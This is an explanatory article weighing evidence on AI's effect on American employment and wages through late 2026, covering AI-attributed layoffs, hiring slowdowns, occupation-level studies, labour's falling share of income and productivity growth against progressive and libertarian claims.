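Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, *Fortune* reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers normally lay off each month. Companies' explanations are also unreliable, because an executive may cite AI rather than admit that sales are poor. The count also leaves out companies that quietly stop hiring.

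Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend. But a laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician in Ohio, and most of the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished. The difference between Goldman's two estimates, 111,000, therefore shouldn't be read as the number of jobs AI has created.

AI's effect on jobs may show up more in hiring than in layoffs. In November 2026, American payrolls fell by 6,000 while unemployment was only 4.0%, according to HRD America, so few people were losing jobs but newcomers to the job market had trouble finding them. AI could be one cause, but interest rates, trade policy and weak demand can also slow hiring.

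Researchers can isolate AI's effect better by comparing occupations. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Pay had hardly changed, which is some evidence against the idea that the threat of replacement was already lowering wages. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 occupations. Both studies cover a period before the much more capable systems of 2026.

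The figure progressives are most likely to cite is labour's share of national income. The International Business Times reported that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of it in the third quarter of 2026, and that 2026 could be the first full year below half since records began in 1929. But the share was about 58% in 1970, and most of the decline since then came before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Economists have blamed offshoring, weaker unions and the growth of very large companies that employ few people relative to their revenue. In 2020 David Autor and colleagues documented the growth of these companies, which fits the progressive account of concentrated power but doesn't depend on AI.

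The data don't support the libertarian account much better. If cheap AI were already making most workers far more productive, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that it grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range of growth rates for the past two years.

Labour's share could also fall because people left their jobs to work for themselves, which libertarians would welcome. The figure counts only employees' pay, so it would exclude the copywriter's income if she left her agency, even if she earned more by herself. To know whether AI was freeing workers or weakening them, researchers would have to follow the same people as they changed jobs, and compare what they earned and what they could refuse.
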